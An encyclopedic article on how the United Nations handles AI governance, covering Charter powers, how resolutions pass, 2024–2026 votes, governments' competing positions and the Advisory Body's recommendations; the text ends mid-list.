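# The United Nations and the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence

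## How the United Nations works and how AI reached its agenda

The United Nations (UN) is an organisation of 193 states, founded in 1945 under a treaty called the UN Charter. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) began largely in its specialised agencies and reached its main political bodies in 2023. Since then the member states have passed a series of resolutions on AI, agreed a compact on digital cooperation, appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts and opened a yearly forum, the *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. None of these binds a government or a company, and governments disagree about whether the UN should go further.

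They do not share a definition of AI either. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), notes that no universal definition exists. It describes AI broadly as systems that learn, solve problems, make predictions and take decisions at a level comparable to human intelligence.

### What each body may do by law

Every member state has a seat and one vote in the General Assembly. Under Articles 10 to 14 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope, start studies, encourage the development of international law and make recommendations to states or to the Security Council. It may not make recommendations on a dispute the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks for them. Assembly resolutions on AI do not legally bind states. The Assembly can also sponsor the negotiation of a treaty, but a treaty binds only the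 states that join it.

The Assembly's firm powers are over the UN's own affairs. It approves the budget and divides the cost among the members (Article 17), and it may create subsidiary bodies (Article 22). It could therefore set up a scientific panel on AI and appoint its members, but it could not oblige a company, or the government of the country where it operates, to show the panel anything.

The Security Council has 15 members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. Once the Council has found a threat to the peace, it may order measures that range from cutting trade and communications to the use of armed force. But non-procedural decisions need nine votes, and under Article 27 any permanent member can veto them by voting against. The veto matters greatly for AI because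 the companies that build the most capable systems are concentrated in the United States and China, and either government could block a decision aimed at its own industry. The Council can also debate a subject without making a decision. The UN's *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025) is a transcript from an open debate on AI that the Council held over several sittings that September.

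The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff, the Secretariat, and is appointed by the Assembly on the Council's recommendation. Under Article 99 of the Charter, the Secretary-General may bring to the Council any matter that could threaten international peace, but cannot make rules for states. The office's influence comes from gathering experts, publishing reports and pressing governments in public. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Minkara, writing on the website of the UN's information centre in Washington, traces the scientific panel directly to a recommendation of that body.

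Specialised agencies such as UNESCO (education, science and culture) and the International Telecommunication Union are separate organisations, not departments of the UN. States founded each one by its own treaty, and each has its own members, budget and governing conference. The Charter (Articles 57 to 63) allows the UN to recommend that the agencies coordinate their work, but the UN cannot give them orders. An agency can therefore act before the Assembly does. UNESCO's members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021, more than two years before the Assembly passed its first general resolution on AI.

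The Assembly created the Human Rights Council in 2006 and elects its 47 member states. The Charter does not mention the Council. It passes resolutions, appoints independent experts, opens inquiries and reviews the record of every UN member, but like the Assembly, it cannot compel anyone. Some texts it backs are meant for companies as well as governments, including the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which it endorsed in June 2011 and which the Assembly later cited when it turned to AI.

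### How a text becomes a resolution

All member states sit in each of the General Assembly's six Main Committees, three of which are relevant to AI. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, including military AI. The Second handles economic and financial questions, and the programme the UN announced for its 2026 session includes trade, poverty and information technology for development. The Third handles human rights and other social, humanitarian and cultural questions. The same software can come up in more than one committee. Face recognition, for example, is a matter for the First Committee when an army uses it on a drone and for the Third when police use it on a crowd.

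A resolution normally begins with one state, its sponsor. The UN's *Action Phase*, a guide for people who simulate UN meetings, describes the steps that follow:

1. The sponsor writes a draft, invites other states to co-sponsor it, and tables it, which means submitting it formally under an item of the agenda.
2. The Secretariat issues the draft in the six official languages. Its document number contains an "L", for limited distribution.
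3. Delegations negotiate, before or after the tabling. The sponsors own the text and may revise it. Anyone else who wants a change must propose an amendment.
4. If the text would cost money, the Secretary-General supplies an estimate, and the Fifth Committee, which handles the budget, reports on the effect.
5. The committee approves or rejects the draft. Approval is only a recommendation to the plenary, the full Assembly, which takes the final decision.

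Sponsors can take a draft resolution straight to the plenary without going through a committee, and the two most prominent AI texts took that route. The United States led the first, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The draft of 11 March 2024 listed 55 states as sponsors. When the Assembly adopted it ten days later, more than 120 other states had joined the United States in supporting it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. The second, resolution 79/325, is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which sets out how the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue are established and run.

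In November 2026 the Second Committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian daily Коммерсантъ (Kommersant), reports 42. The EconoTimes report gives the date as 25 November, which is probably the date of the press release, because Kommersant had the result online while it was still 24 November in New York. The difference in abstentions does not affect the outcome, because the UN counts only votes for and against, and the draft needed 69 of those 136 votes. The plenary takes up the draft in December, and until then it is not a resolution.

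The Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the plenary for certain "important questions", including recommendations on peace and security. This rule does not apply to the Russian draft, because the draft concerns AI in development. If it did, the draft would need 91 of 136 votes and would fall short by a dozen.

### Consensus and recorded votes

At the UN, consensus means that states adopt a text without a vote because none of them requests one. The UN's guide *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that if 192 states agree on a text and one requests a vote, there is no consensus. A government that dislikes parts of a text may still let it through and then explain its reservations in the meeting, so consensus does not necessarily mean full agreement. When there is a recorded vote, the UN publishes how each state voted.

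Either way, an Assembly resolution on AI is a recommendation, so the difference is political. According to the guide, states that did not vote for a text are less likely to carry it out. This is plausible, but the guide contains no figures to support it.

Because sponsors want to avoid a vote, every delegation gains something close to a veto over the wording. But a delegation that holds out too long may provoke a vote, lose it, and also lose the concessions it had already won. According to PBS's *What is the UN General Assembly and what does it do*, Kofi Annan complained in 2005, as Secretary-General, that the Assembly's pursuit of consensus produced texts at "the lowest common denominator". That pursuit probably explains some of the vagueness in the AI resolutions.

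The Assembly used both methods on the morning of 26 August 2025. It set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue by consensus. At the same meeting, according to a UN press release, the United States demanded a recorded vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost by 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions. American diplomats were plainly willing to stand alone that day, but they did not do so on AI. Six months later, when the Assembly came to appoint the panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote to register its "strong objection", according to the UN's account of the meeting. It can hardly have expected to win. The result was 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

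Calling a vote is also less unusual than it once was. According to the UN's guide, the Assembly adopts roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions by consensus, but that figure is undated, and votes appear more common in the committees that deal with AI. In 2025, by the UN's count, the First Committee adopted 63 texts and voted on 49 of them. Two EconoTimes reports, the one on the AI draft and *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), together show that the Second Committee voted on 21 of the 25 drafts it approved at two meetings in late November 2026. Contested drafts may be grouped together at such meetings, so this is not a fair sample of the committee's year. Still, the vote on the Russian AI text was one of many that week.

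### Military and non-military AI

The Assembly deals with AI under separate sets of civilian and military mandates. The March 2024 resolution uses "AI systems" to mean only systems "in the non-military domain". Nine months later, the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), resolution 79/239, excluded civilian AI. Negotiators restricted the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI over several drafts. The UN's second revision (2025) only described the earlier digital compact as a non-military agreement. The UN's third revision (2025) applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the UN's fourth revision (2025), dated 17 July, extended it to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The adopted resolution kept that wording almost unchanged. The panel's experts may therefore assess a model's use in a bank, but not the same model's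 use in an army's targeting software. All three resolutions state their limits in the preamble, which guides interpretation, rather than in the numbered paragraphs that contain the Assembly's decisions.

The General Assembly took up the wider subject of military AI only in 2024. Before that, UNODA notes, several smaller groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves were discussed separately, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members meet in Geneva. Agreement on military AI has been harder to reach. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that two texts won large majorities in the First Committee, with the United States and Russia opposed. The Assembly also passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2025) by 164 votes to 6. The division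 between civilian and military AI does not apply to the Security Council, whose mandate is peace and security whatever the technology.

### What "frontier AI" means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The term is relative, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 has since fallen behind it without changing. "General-purpose" means that one system can write software, draft a contract or help plan a laboratory experiment without being built specifically for any of those tasks. A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, have the computing power and staff to produce such systems. The Assembly has not created a separate mandate for frontier models. Its resolution 79/325 deals with AI as a whole, so the same terms of reference cover a crop-advice app and a frontier model. Military and civilian AI are also hardest to separate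 in the case of frontier models, because a company can sell the same model to a hospital and to a defence ministry.

### Chronology, 2021 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November 2021 | UNESCO's General Conference adopts the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence |
| 18 July 2023 | The Security Council holds its first meeting on AI |
| October 2023 | The Secretary-General sets up the High-Level Advisory Body on AI |
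| 22 December 2023 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/241 on lethal autonomous weapons |
| 21 March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/265, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, without a vote |
| 1 July 2024 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, on help for countries to build AI capacity |
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* |
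| 22 September 2024 | The General Assembly adopts the Pact for the Future, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex |
| 24 December 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 79/239, on military AI |
| 26 August 2025 | The UN General Assembly sets up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, without a vote |
| September 2025 | The Security Council holds an open debate on AI |
| 1 December 2025 | The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 80/57, on lethal autonomous weapons, by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions |
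| 12 February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the panel's 40 members by 117 to 2 with 2 abstentions |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The UN holds the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, where the panel presents its preliminary report |
| November 2026 | The conventional weapons treaty's review conference ends with an agreement to keep talking about autonomous weapons |
| 24 November 2026 | The Second Committee approves Russia's draft on AI governance by 79 to 57 |

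## What governments want the United Nations to do about AI

Governments hold four main views of what the UN should do about AI. China, Russia, Cuba and much of the developing world want it to be the main place where states make the rules. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea want it to bring governments together and connect rules made elsewhere. The United States wants it to have no governing role. The Secretary-General and some smaller states want an agreed framework with independent oversight of the most powerful systems.

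Dozens of governments stated their positions at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene* and *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* contain automatic transcripts of the plenary sessions from the first and second days. Most ministers had three minutes before the organisers cut the microphone. The speeches therefore show each government's priorities, but the absence of a demand is weak evidence that a government does not support it.

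Most governments wanted help from the United Nations rather than restraints on AI. The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

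### The UN as the main place for rules

Pakistan's technology minister made the case for UN rule-making most directly. She said countries that have "just started climbing" should write the norms and standards together with those already at the top. She argued that because other countries build and control the main models, the benefits go to countries that already have the capability, while lost jobs, biased systems and new dependencies fall on the people least able to absorb them. This is an argument about consent, since people in Pakistan have to live with the technology and the UN is the only forum where their government has the same vote as the governments of the countries that build it.

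According to Tanner and colleagues, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries.

China has for some time favored the UN as the main forum for AI governance. In 2024 its ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" for the task, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support to Equalize Global AI*. In Geneva, China's industry minister described the UN as the "primary channel" for it. After the committee vote on Russia's draft in November 2026, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that the draft's supporters did not want "a handful of states and corporations" dictating their digital future, according to *Russia Challenges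 Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Cuba argued in the same debate that developing countries need a real part in setting the rules as well as in making and using the technology, EconoTimes reports.

These governments' proposals for the UN are less radical than the claim of primacy suggests. Zambia spoke in Geneva for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which includes China and Russia. According to the United Nations transcript, the group asserts every country's right to choose its own path and protect its "technological sovereignty". It calls on developers to obey the laws of the countries where people use their products, especially on data and information security, and urges states not to impose unilateral economic measures that break international law. It names no country, but the last point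 fits American export controls on advanced chips. The group also calls on states to share risk assessment tools and safety test data, but it does not propose that anyone inspect developers or limit what they may build.

The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together with China, also asked for few rules. Uruguay, speaking for the group, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The group wanted permanent support for capacity-building, voluntary funding, a Dialogue that leads to action, and better coordination among UN bodies. The South Centre (2026), a policy organisation set up by developing countries, asked governments to carry out existing commitments, with financing and measurable progress.

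Each of these states has something to gain. Developing countries could get money and computing power, and stay free to regulate AI as they choose. China could win allies against export controls and users for its open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Russia has no company at the frontier of AI, so it has more influence in a forum where countries vote than in one where influence depends on the strength of their industries. China also has an alternative to the UN, because 29 countries signed its agreement in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization.

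### The UN as a link between rules made elsewhere

The Netherlands' digital minister told the second day's plenary that governments should aim for interoperability, meaning that countries write their own rules on shared foundations so that one regulator can, for example, accept a safety test done for another. She was not calling for "one rulebook for the world". She named some of the foundations: the principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) and the G20, the UNESCO recommendation, and international human rights law.

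The practical argument for coordinating AI rules is that rules already exist and the differences between them cost money. In the United Nations transcript, Rwanda's minister complained that entrepreneurs struggle to cross borders "when every market has a different rulebook". She wanted African states to harmonise their regulations, and 49 of them had adopted a joint declaration on AI in Kigali the year before. Singapore is working with two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, on common methods for testing generative AI. Neither project needs a new UN rule, but both would benefit from a place where governments can compare their work.

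The United Kingdom wanted the UN to build a common base of evidence, help countries put existing principles into practice, and help them find support and expertise. The European Union put more weight on science. In its statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), it warned of a "race to the bottom" and asked for a factual baseline free of outside pressure. It would judge the Dialogue by the clarity it brings and by whether participants show they are willing to keep working together, criteria that almost any orderly meeting could meet.

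South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, was more ambitious when he chaired the Security Council's debate in September 2025. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he said that if AI brought humanity down, the probable cause would be a failure to establish "common global norms". But he expected states to keep competing for national advantage while they cooperated, and he did not ask for a UN regulator. Japan voted against Russia's draft in 2026 and has put much of its effort into the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary code and reporting scheme it launched through the G7 group of rich democracies.

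Most of these governments have rules or institutions they would like others to use. European companies must already comply with the EU's AI Act, so they lose less to foreign competitors if other countries adopt compatible laws. The United Kingdom has a large AI Security Institute and hosts the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that 30 countries commissioned, so British expertise counts for more when the UN relies more on evidence. Japan and South Korea can protect the influence they have in smaller groups.

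Making countries' AI rules interoperable does much less for a country that has few such rules. Malawi's minister said that his country lacks the scale of richer ones, "yet we are expected to meet the same high standards". He listed unreliable electricity, expensive data and low digital literacy, and described a choice between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind. Indonesia also wants interoperability, but its minister added the condition of "capacity before compliance".

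### No governing role

The United States has changed its policy more than any other major power. In March 2024 it sponsored the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which President Biden's national security adviser had called a "historic step forward", Global Issues reports. That summer it supported China's resolution on capacity-building. In December 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* describes the meeting as largely constructive despite tension among the United States, China and Russia.

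Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The next month, Vice President J.D. Vance went to the AI summit in Paris. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, later said the aim was to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration opposed the creation of AI governance frameworks by international bodies.

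Kratsios took that policy to the Security Council in September 2025. He said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control and global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, contrasts his remarks with the UN's launch of the Global Dialogue the next day. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his argument that AI adoption could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

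The White House opposes global AI standards partly because it does not want to give authority to organisations whose standards Russia and China can help write, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, gave another reason at the Geneva meeting, saying that industry understands the state and direction of AI development and government does not. She called voluntary cooperation between the two the only approach to AI security "agile enough to meet challenges as they arise".

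The point about knowledge is strong, because if Washington cannot keep up with companies in its own country, a committee of 193 states will find it harder. But the gap exists partly because companies decide what to disclose, and governments can narrow it. Tanner and colleagues report that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The administration evidently values early access, but it objects to sharing control with other governments.

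The United States also has a commercial interest. In Geneva, Strickland offered to spread the "full AI stack", from chips to applications, through deals with partner countries. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents American exports as a route to "real AI sovereignty" and an alternative to global governance. The Group of Friends means something different by sovereignty. On the first day in Geneva, a speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a charity, warned that if a health ministry runs a foreign model on a foreign cloud, its donors have paid for "access, not capability".

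The United States has moved its AI diplomacy to groups that it chooses. Its main project is Pax Silica, an initiative begun in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs. By the summer of 2026 Pax Silica had 24 signatories, and 34 countries had joined the United States in a separate statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. In these groups the United States can offer technology and investment to partners it selects, whereas it has one vote in the General Assembly.

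The US position has changed, but less than its language has. The Biden administration never offered the UN control over American companies, but it did use the UN to set expectations, which the Trump administration sees little point in doing. The United States has not withdrawn from the UN process. It let the General Assembly create the scientific panel and the Dialogue without a vote, though it later opposed the appointment of the panel's members. In June 2026 a State Department official saw value in international coordination on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov. Strickland's speech the next month was milder than those of Kratsios, her superior, and she did not repeat his rejection before her time ran out.

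President Trump maintained the main US position in November 2026. He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

### A framework with independent oversight

In Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres went beyond coordination and asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", shared methods to evaluate and verify risks, and standards for any system with global reach. He compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which people trust because governments hold the makers to account. He also said companies are running an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". In November 2026 he called for a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera.

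Eswatini's prime minister came closest to this position. He said voluntary principles are not enough and asked for "rules that can be audited", with remedies people can use and legal frameworks enforceable across borders. Georgia's president wanted a "robust international legal architecture" to balance concentrated power and prevent existential risks. Luxembourg's prime minister was ready for binding rules wherever voluntary principles fall short, but his example was military AI, on which many more governments favour a treaty. All three speeches are in the United Nations transcript of the first day.

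Bahrain is leading what its minister called exploratory work towards a study for a global AI treaty, together with the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. The work is still a long way from a negotiation, and the minister promised "respect for national policy priorities".

Small states have good reason to want enforceable rules. They cannot pressure a company by threatening to close an important market, and they cannot test frontier models themselves. Enforceable rules would give them legal claims that do not depend on their size. The UN Secretariat also has an interest in a framework, because it would probably enlarge the Secretariat's role.

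The main technical obstacle is verification. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Security Council in September 2025 that agreements on AI need to be verifiable because countries may not trust each other, and that researchers are still developing the software and hardware for this. Neither Guterres nor the three leaders explained in Geneva who would inspect a frontier developer or what would happen if it refused. Of the four proposals, theirs is the most demanding but has the least powerful backers, and Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026.

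### Divisions inside the blocs

The blocs are less united than their joint statements suggest. Zambia read out the Group of Friends' statement in July, but in November it abstained on Russia's draft because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to attend the next Dialogue. Among other African governments, Kenya wanted "a common baseline for safety" without uniform laws, while Mali asked for an international framework with clear rules. Eswatini's call for enforceable law went further than the Group of 77's joint statement.

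At the Dialogue, India called it "a deciding forum", which is more than the Assembly's mandate allows. But India's minister also said that the Global South could not take part meaningfully until it closed its capacity gaps, and that India's own policy avoids stifling innovation. India needs the UN less than most developing countries do. It hosted the global AI summit in February 2026, and France invited it to the G7 that June.

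Brazil belongs to the Group of 77 but has its own tradition of internet governance. Its government and its Internet Steering Committee led NetMundial, which produced guidelines for giving companies, engineers and civil society a formal role in decisions. This approach is hard to reconcile with the view, common among advocates of UN primacy, that states should be in charge.

The Gulf states of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates speak for countries excluded from AI while building large AI industries that would gain customers if computing power spread more widely. Saudi Arabia's minister protested that two countries hold 90 per cent of the world's computing power, then described plans for six gigawatts of capacity and presented the kingdom as the "partner of choice". According to the UAE Mission to the UN (2026), the UAE aligned itself with the Group of 77 and the Arab League at a UN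 meeting in June. Its minister told the Dialogue that institutions like the UN could be "custodians" of AI's direction, and that his country was investing in AI infrastructure in Africa and South America.

Small island states also want different things. The minister from the Maldives, a country of about half a million people, wanted sound digital foundations, long-term training and systems that work together, but did not ask for oversight of frontier companies. The minister judged AI governance by whether a government on a distant island could use the tools safely.

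Several governments belong to more than one camp. El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue less than two weeks after the summit at which it joined Pax Silica. Costa Rica, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU also joined, although Costa Rica's minister objected in Geneva that a few countries design AI, set its standards and capture its value. These governments treat a voice at the UN and a supply of American technology as compatible aims, and their speeches in Geneva are a poor guide to what they would give up for either.

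### The questions in dispute

Much of the quarrel turns on predictions about what the UN can do, and its record can test some of them.

1. Can a text acceptable to 193 states be specific enough to matter? Advocates of UN rules have to show that it can. Many of the states that want the UN to lead also want to keep their own freedom of action, and that pushes the wording towards principles.

2. Can science under UN auspices be independent? The EU and the United Kingdom place much of their hope in the panel. That hope fails if governments choose the experts for political reasons, or if companies withhold the evidence the experts need.

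3. Does an open forum change the conduct of those who build AI? Guterres wants the Dialogue to turn participation into "global action". Good evidence would be a developer that delayed a release, or published test results, because of something that happened there.

4. Does taking part bring resources? By Guterres's account, private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" beside it. The Group of 77 needs the Dialogue to produce money, and so far the financing options before states are voluntary.

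5. Do UN standards alter practice? UNESCO's director-general told the Dialogue that his agency works with more than 80 countries on AI and has trained over 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff. Those numbers measure activity. A change in practice would be a ministry that dropped a harmful system, or a court that gave someone a remedy.

6. Can the UN deal with AI as a security matter? The Dialogue covers only civilian AI, but Guterres pointed out that the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield. The Security Council can take up military uses, subject to the vetoes of the two leading AI powers.

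7. Would a smaller group do better on frontier risk? An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. It would need far fewer signatures than a UN treaty, but it would give the other 191 member states no say, and it would depend on two governments that currently want opposite things from the UN.

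## The Secretary-General's technology office and Advisory Body on AI

The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue both originated in the work of a committee of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in 2023 without a vote. The Charter makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer and lets the holder appoint staff under rules the General Assembly sets. A Secretary-General can therefore name an envoy, convene a committee, commission a report and look for donors to pay for it, but permanent posts in the regular budget need the Assembly's approval. Guterres expanded his work on AI using the powers he held alone, and in late 2024 he had to ask the Assembly for posts and money.

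### From envoy to permanent office

In June 2019 a panel advising Guterres on digital cooperation proposed a technology envoy. According to ICANNWiki's *Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, the envoy was to identify emerging problems, encourage governments and others to work together, and advise UN leaders. Guterres adopted the idea and in 2022 appointed Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian diplomat who had chaired UN talks on autonomous weapons.

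A later Secretary-General could have closed the envoy's office, but in September 2024 member states used the Global Digital Compact to request a proposal for a permanent one. The Assembly approved the proposal on 24 December, and a week later the envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), still led by Gill.

UN ODET's *Who we are* lists five tasks for the office: advising UN leaders on technology, promoting digital cooperation, supporting policy discussions, coordinating the UN system and following up on the compact. The follow-up includes the compact's decisions on AI governance, according to the United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025). Those decisions led to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. ODET coordinates the Secretariat's work for both, but it can coordinate the specialised agencies only by persuasion.

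Guterres asked the Assembly for ten new posts for ODET, from a director down to an administrative assistant. CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* quotes the Assembly's advisory committee on budgets, which recommended against all ten. The committee thought converting existing posts would be enough at first, and it wanted a map of the UN's other coordination bodies to make sure ODET did not duplicate them. The Assembly's Fifth Committee followed this advice.

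Guterres requested $8.5 million for the whole Pact for the Future in 2025, and states approved $2.9 million and seven new posts, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. ODET was one part of the Pact. The UN's regular budget that year was $3.7 billion. ODET thus started with a broader mandate than the envoy's office but little more than the staff it inherited.

### The 39 advisers

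Guterres had also proposed an advisory body on AI in his 2020 plan for digital cooperation. He did not convene it until 26 October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT, which had prompted a series of summits and declarations. Under its terms of reference, printed in the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the body was to analyse the options by the end of 2023. A second report, due in August 2024, could detail the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency.

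Governments and the public nominated more than 2,000 people for the advisory body. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Other members included the United Arab Emirates' AI minister, a Franciscan theologian, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI safety. Gill was also a member, and his office supplied the secretariat, which donors funded.

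The interim report came out in December 2023, less than two months after the body began work. It set out five principles and listed functions that international institutions might perform, ordered from the least to the most authority each would need, from scanning for new developments to enforcing compliance with agreed norms.

The consultations took up most of the following spring. The Advisory Body held 18 expert sessions with more than 500 participants, on subjects ranging from agriculture to religion, and received more than 250 written submissions. Its secretariat surveyed about 350 experts on the risks of AI and about 120 on the opportunities. The members met in person as a full group only three times, in New York, Geneva and Singapore.

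The Advisory Body added a recommendation on training data to its final report in response to complaints that the interim report had not explained how companies threaten people's rights and concentrate economic power by collecting training data and keeping it secret. It did not recommend the new entity with "muscle and teeth" that other respondents wanted.

### The seven recommendations

In its final report, published on 19 September 2024, the Advisory Body identified three kinds of gap in AI governance: many countries had no part in it, existing efforts were poorly coordinated, and commitments often led to no action. The table compares the report's seven proposals with what had happened by late 2026.

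| Recommendation | Gap | Proposed design | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Governments know much less about AI than the companies that build it | 30–50 unpaid experts who write a yearly report, quarterly digests and reports on urgent issues | The Assembly created a panel of 40 in August 2025, and its preliminary report came out in July 2026 |
| Policy dialogue | Most states have no regular forum on AI governance | Meetings twice a year alongside other UN events, with companies and civil society present | The Global Dialogue meets once a year and first met in July 2026 |
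| Standards exchange | Standards bodies have no agreed definitions of terms such as "safety" and "fairness" | A register of definitions and standards, and a forum to compare them | The ITU, ISO and IEC opened a shared database of AI standards in 2025 |
| Capacity network | Many countries lack trained people, computing power and data | Linked centres affiliated with the UN, ideally one or two in each region | The Group of 77 was still asking for permanent support for capacity-building in July 2026 |
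| Global fund | No existing fund has the size or the mandate to help countries build AI capacity | Money and gifts in kind from governments and companies, under independent management | States had only voluntary financing options before them |
| Data framework | Countries have no common approach to the origin and use of training data | Shared principles, model contracts and data trusts, developed through a body such as the UN's trade law commission | States set up a working group on data governance in general |
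| AI office | UN agencies work on AI separately and without an overall strategy | A small office under the Secretary-General, with some staff on loan from agencies | ODET opened in January 2025 with a remit that covers all digital technology |

The panel and the Dialogue made the most progress. Both are inexpensive, and neither obliges a government to do anything. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) credits the recommendations with inspiring the states that adopted the Global Digital Compact. That is hard to accept as stated, because diplomats had been negotiating the compact for months and the Assembly adopted it three days after the final report appeared. The influence probably came earlier, since the Advisory Body presented its interim report to member states in January 2024 and briefed them again in March and April.

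Governments also changed who controls the panel. The Advisory Body had suggested choosing the panel's members roughly as Guterres had chosen its own, with the Secretary-General reviewing after three to five years whether to extend the panel. Member states instead had the Assembly create the panel and appoint its experts, which allowed the United States to force a vote on the appointments. The panel's 40 members held their first in-person meeting in Madrid in April 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

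The Advisory Body based its case for the standards exchange on the rapid growth in AI standards. By its count, the main international standards bodies had 3 standards related to AI in 2018 and 117 by June 2024. It wanted the bodies that write standards to agree on definitions, rather than have the UN write more standards. Shared definitions would also help small companies that sell in several countries.

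The most striking evidence for the capacity network was that none of the world's 100 most powerful computing clusters was in a developing country. The Advisory Body acknowledged that most such clusters lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, so the ranking is only a rough guide. The claim also holds only if China is not counted as a developing country, although China considers itself one.

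The Advisory Body put the cost of the fund at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including gifts in kind, which was less than 1 per cent of estimated private investment in AI in 2023. A comparable fund, the UN's Joint SDG Fund, which supports development projects, raised only $57.7 million in 2023 from about 16 donors. Companies had given it $83,155 since 2017 and nothing in 2023. A new fund that counted on companies would have to raise far more from them, and the Advisory Body did not explain why it would.

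The proposed AI office was meant to coordinate the UN's own work on AI. The Advisory Body listed 29 non-binding documents on AI from the UN and related organisations, and another 27 texts, mostly treaties, that might apply to AI. ODET can help agencies avoid duplicating each other's work, but AI is only one of its subjects, and it did not get the ten posts that Guterres requested.

### The 118 countries

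The best-known finding in the report is that 118 countries were party to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. The Advisory Body chose seven initiatives from outside the UN and counted how many of them each of the 193 member states had joined:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
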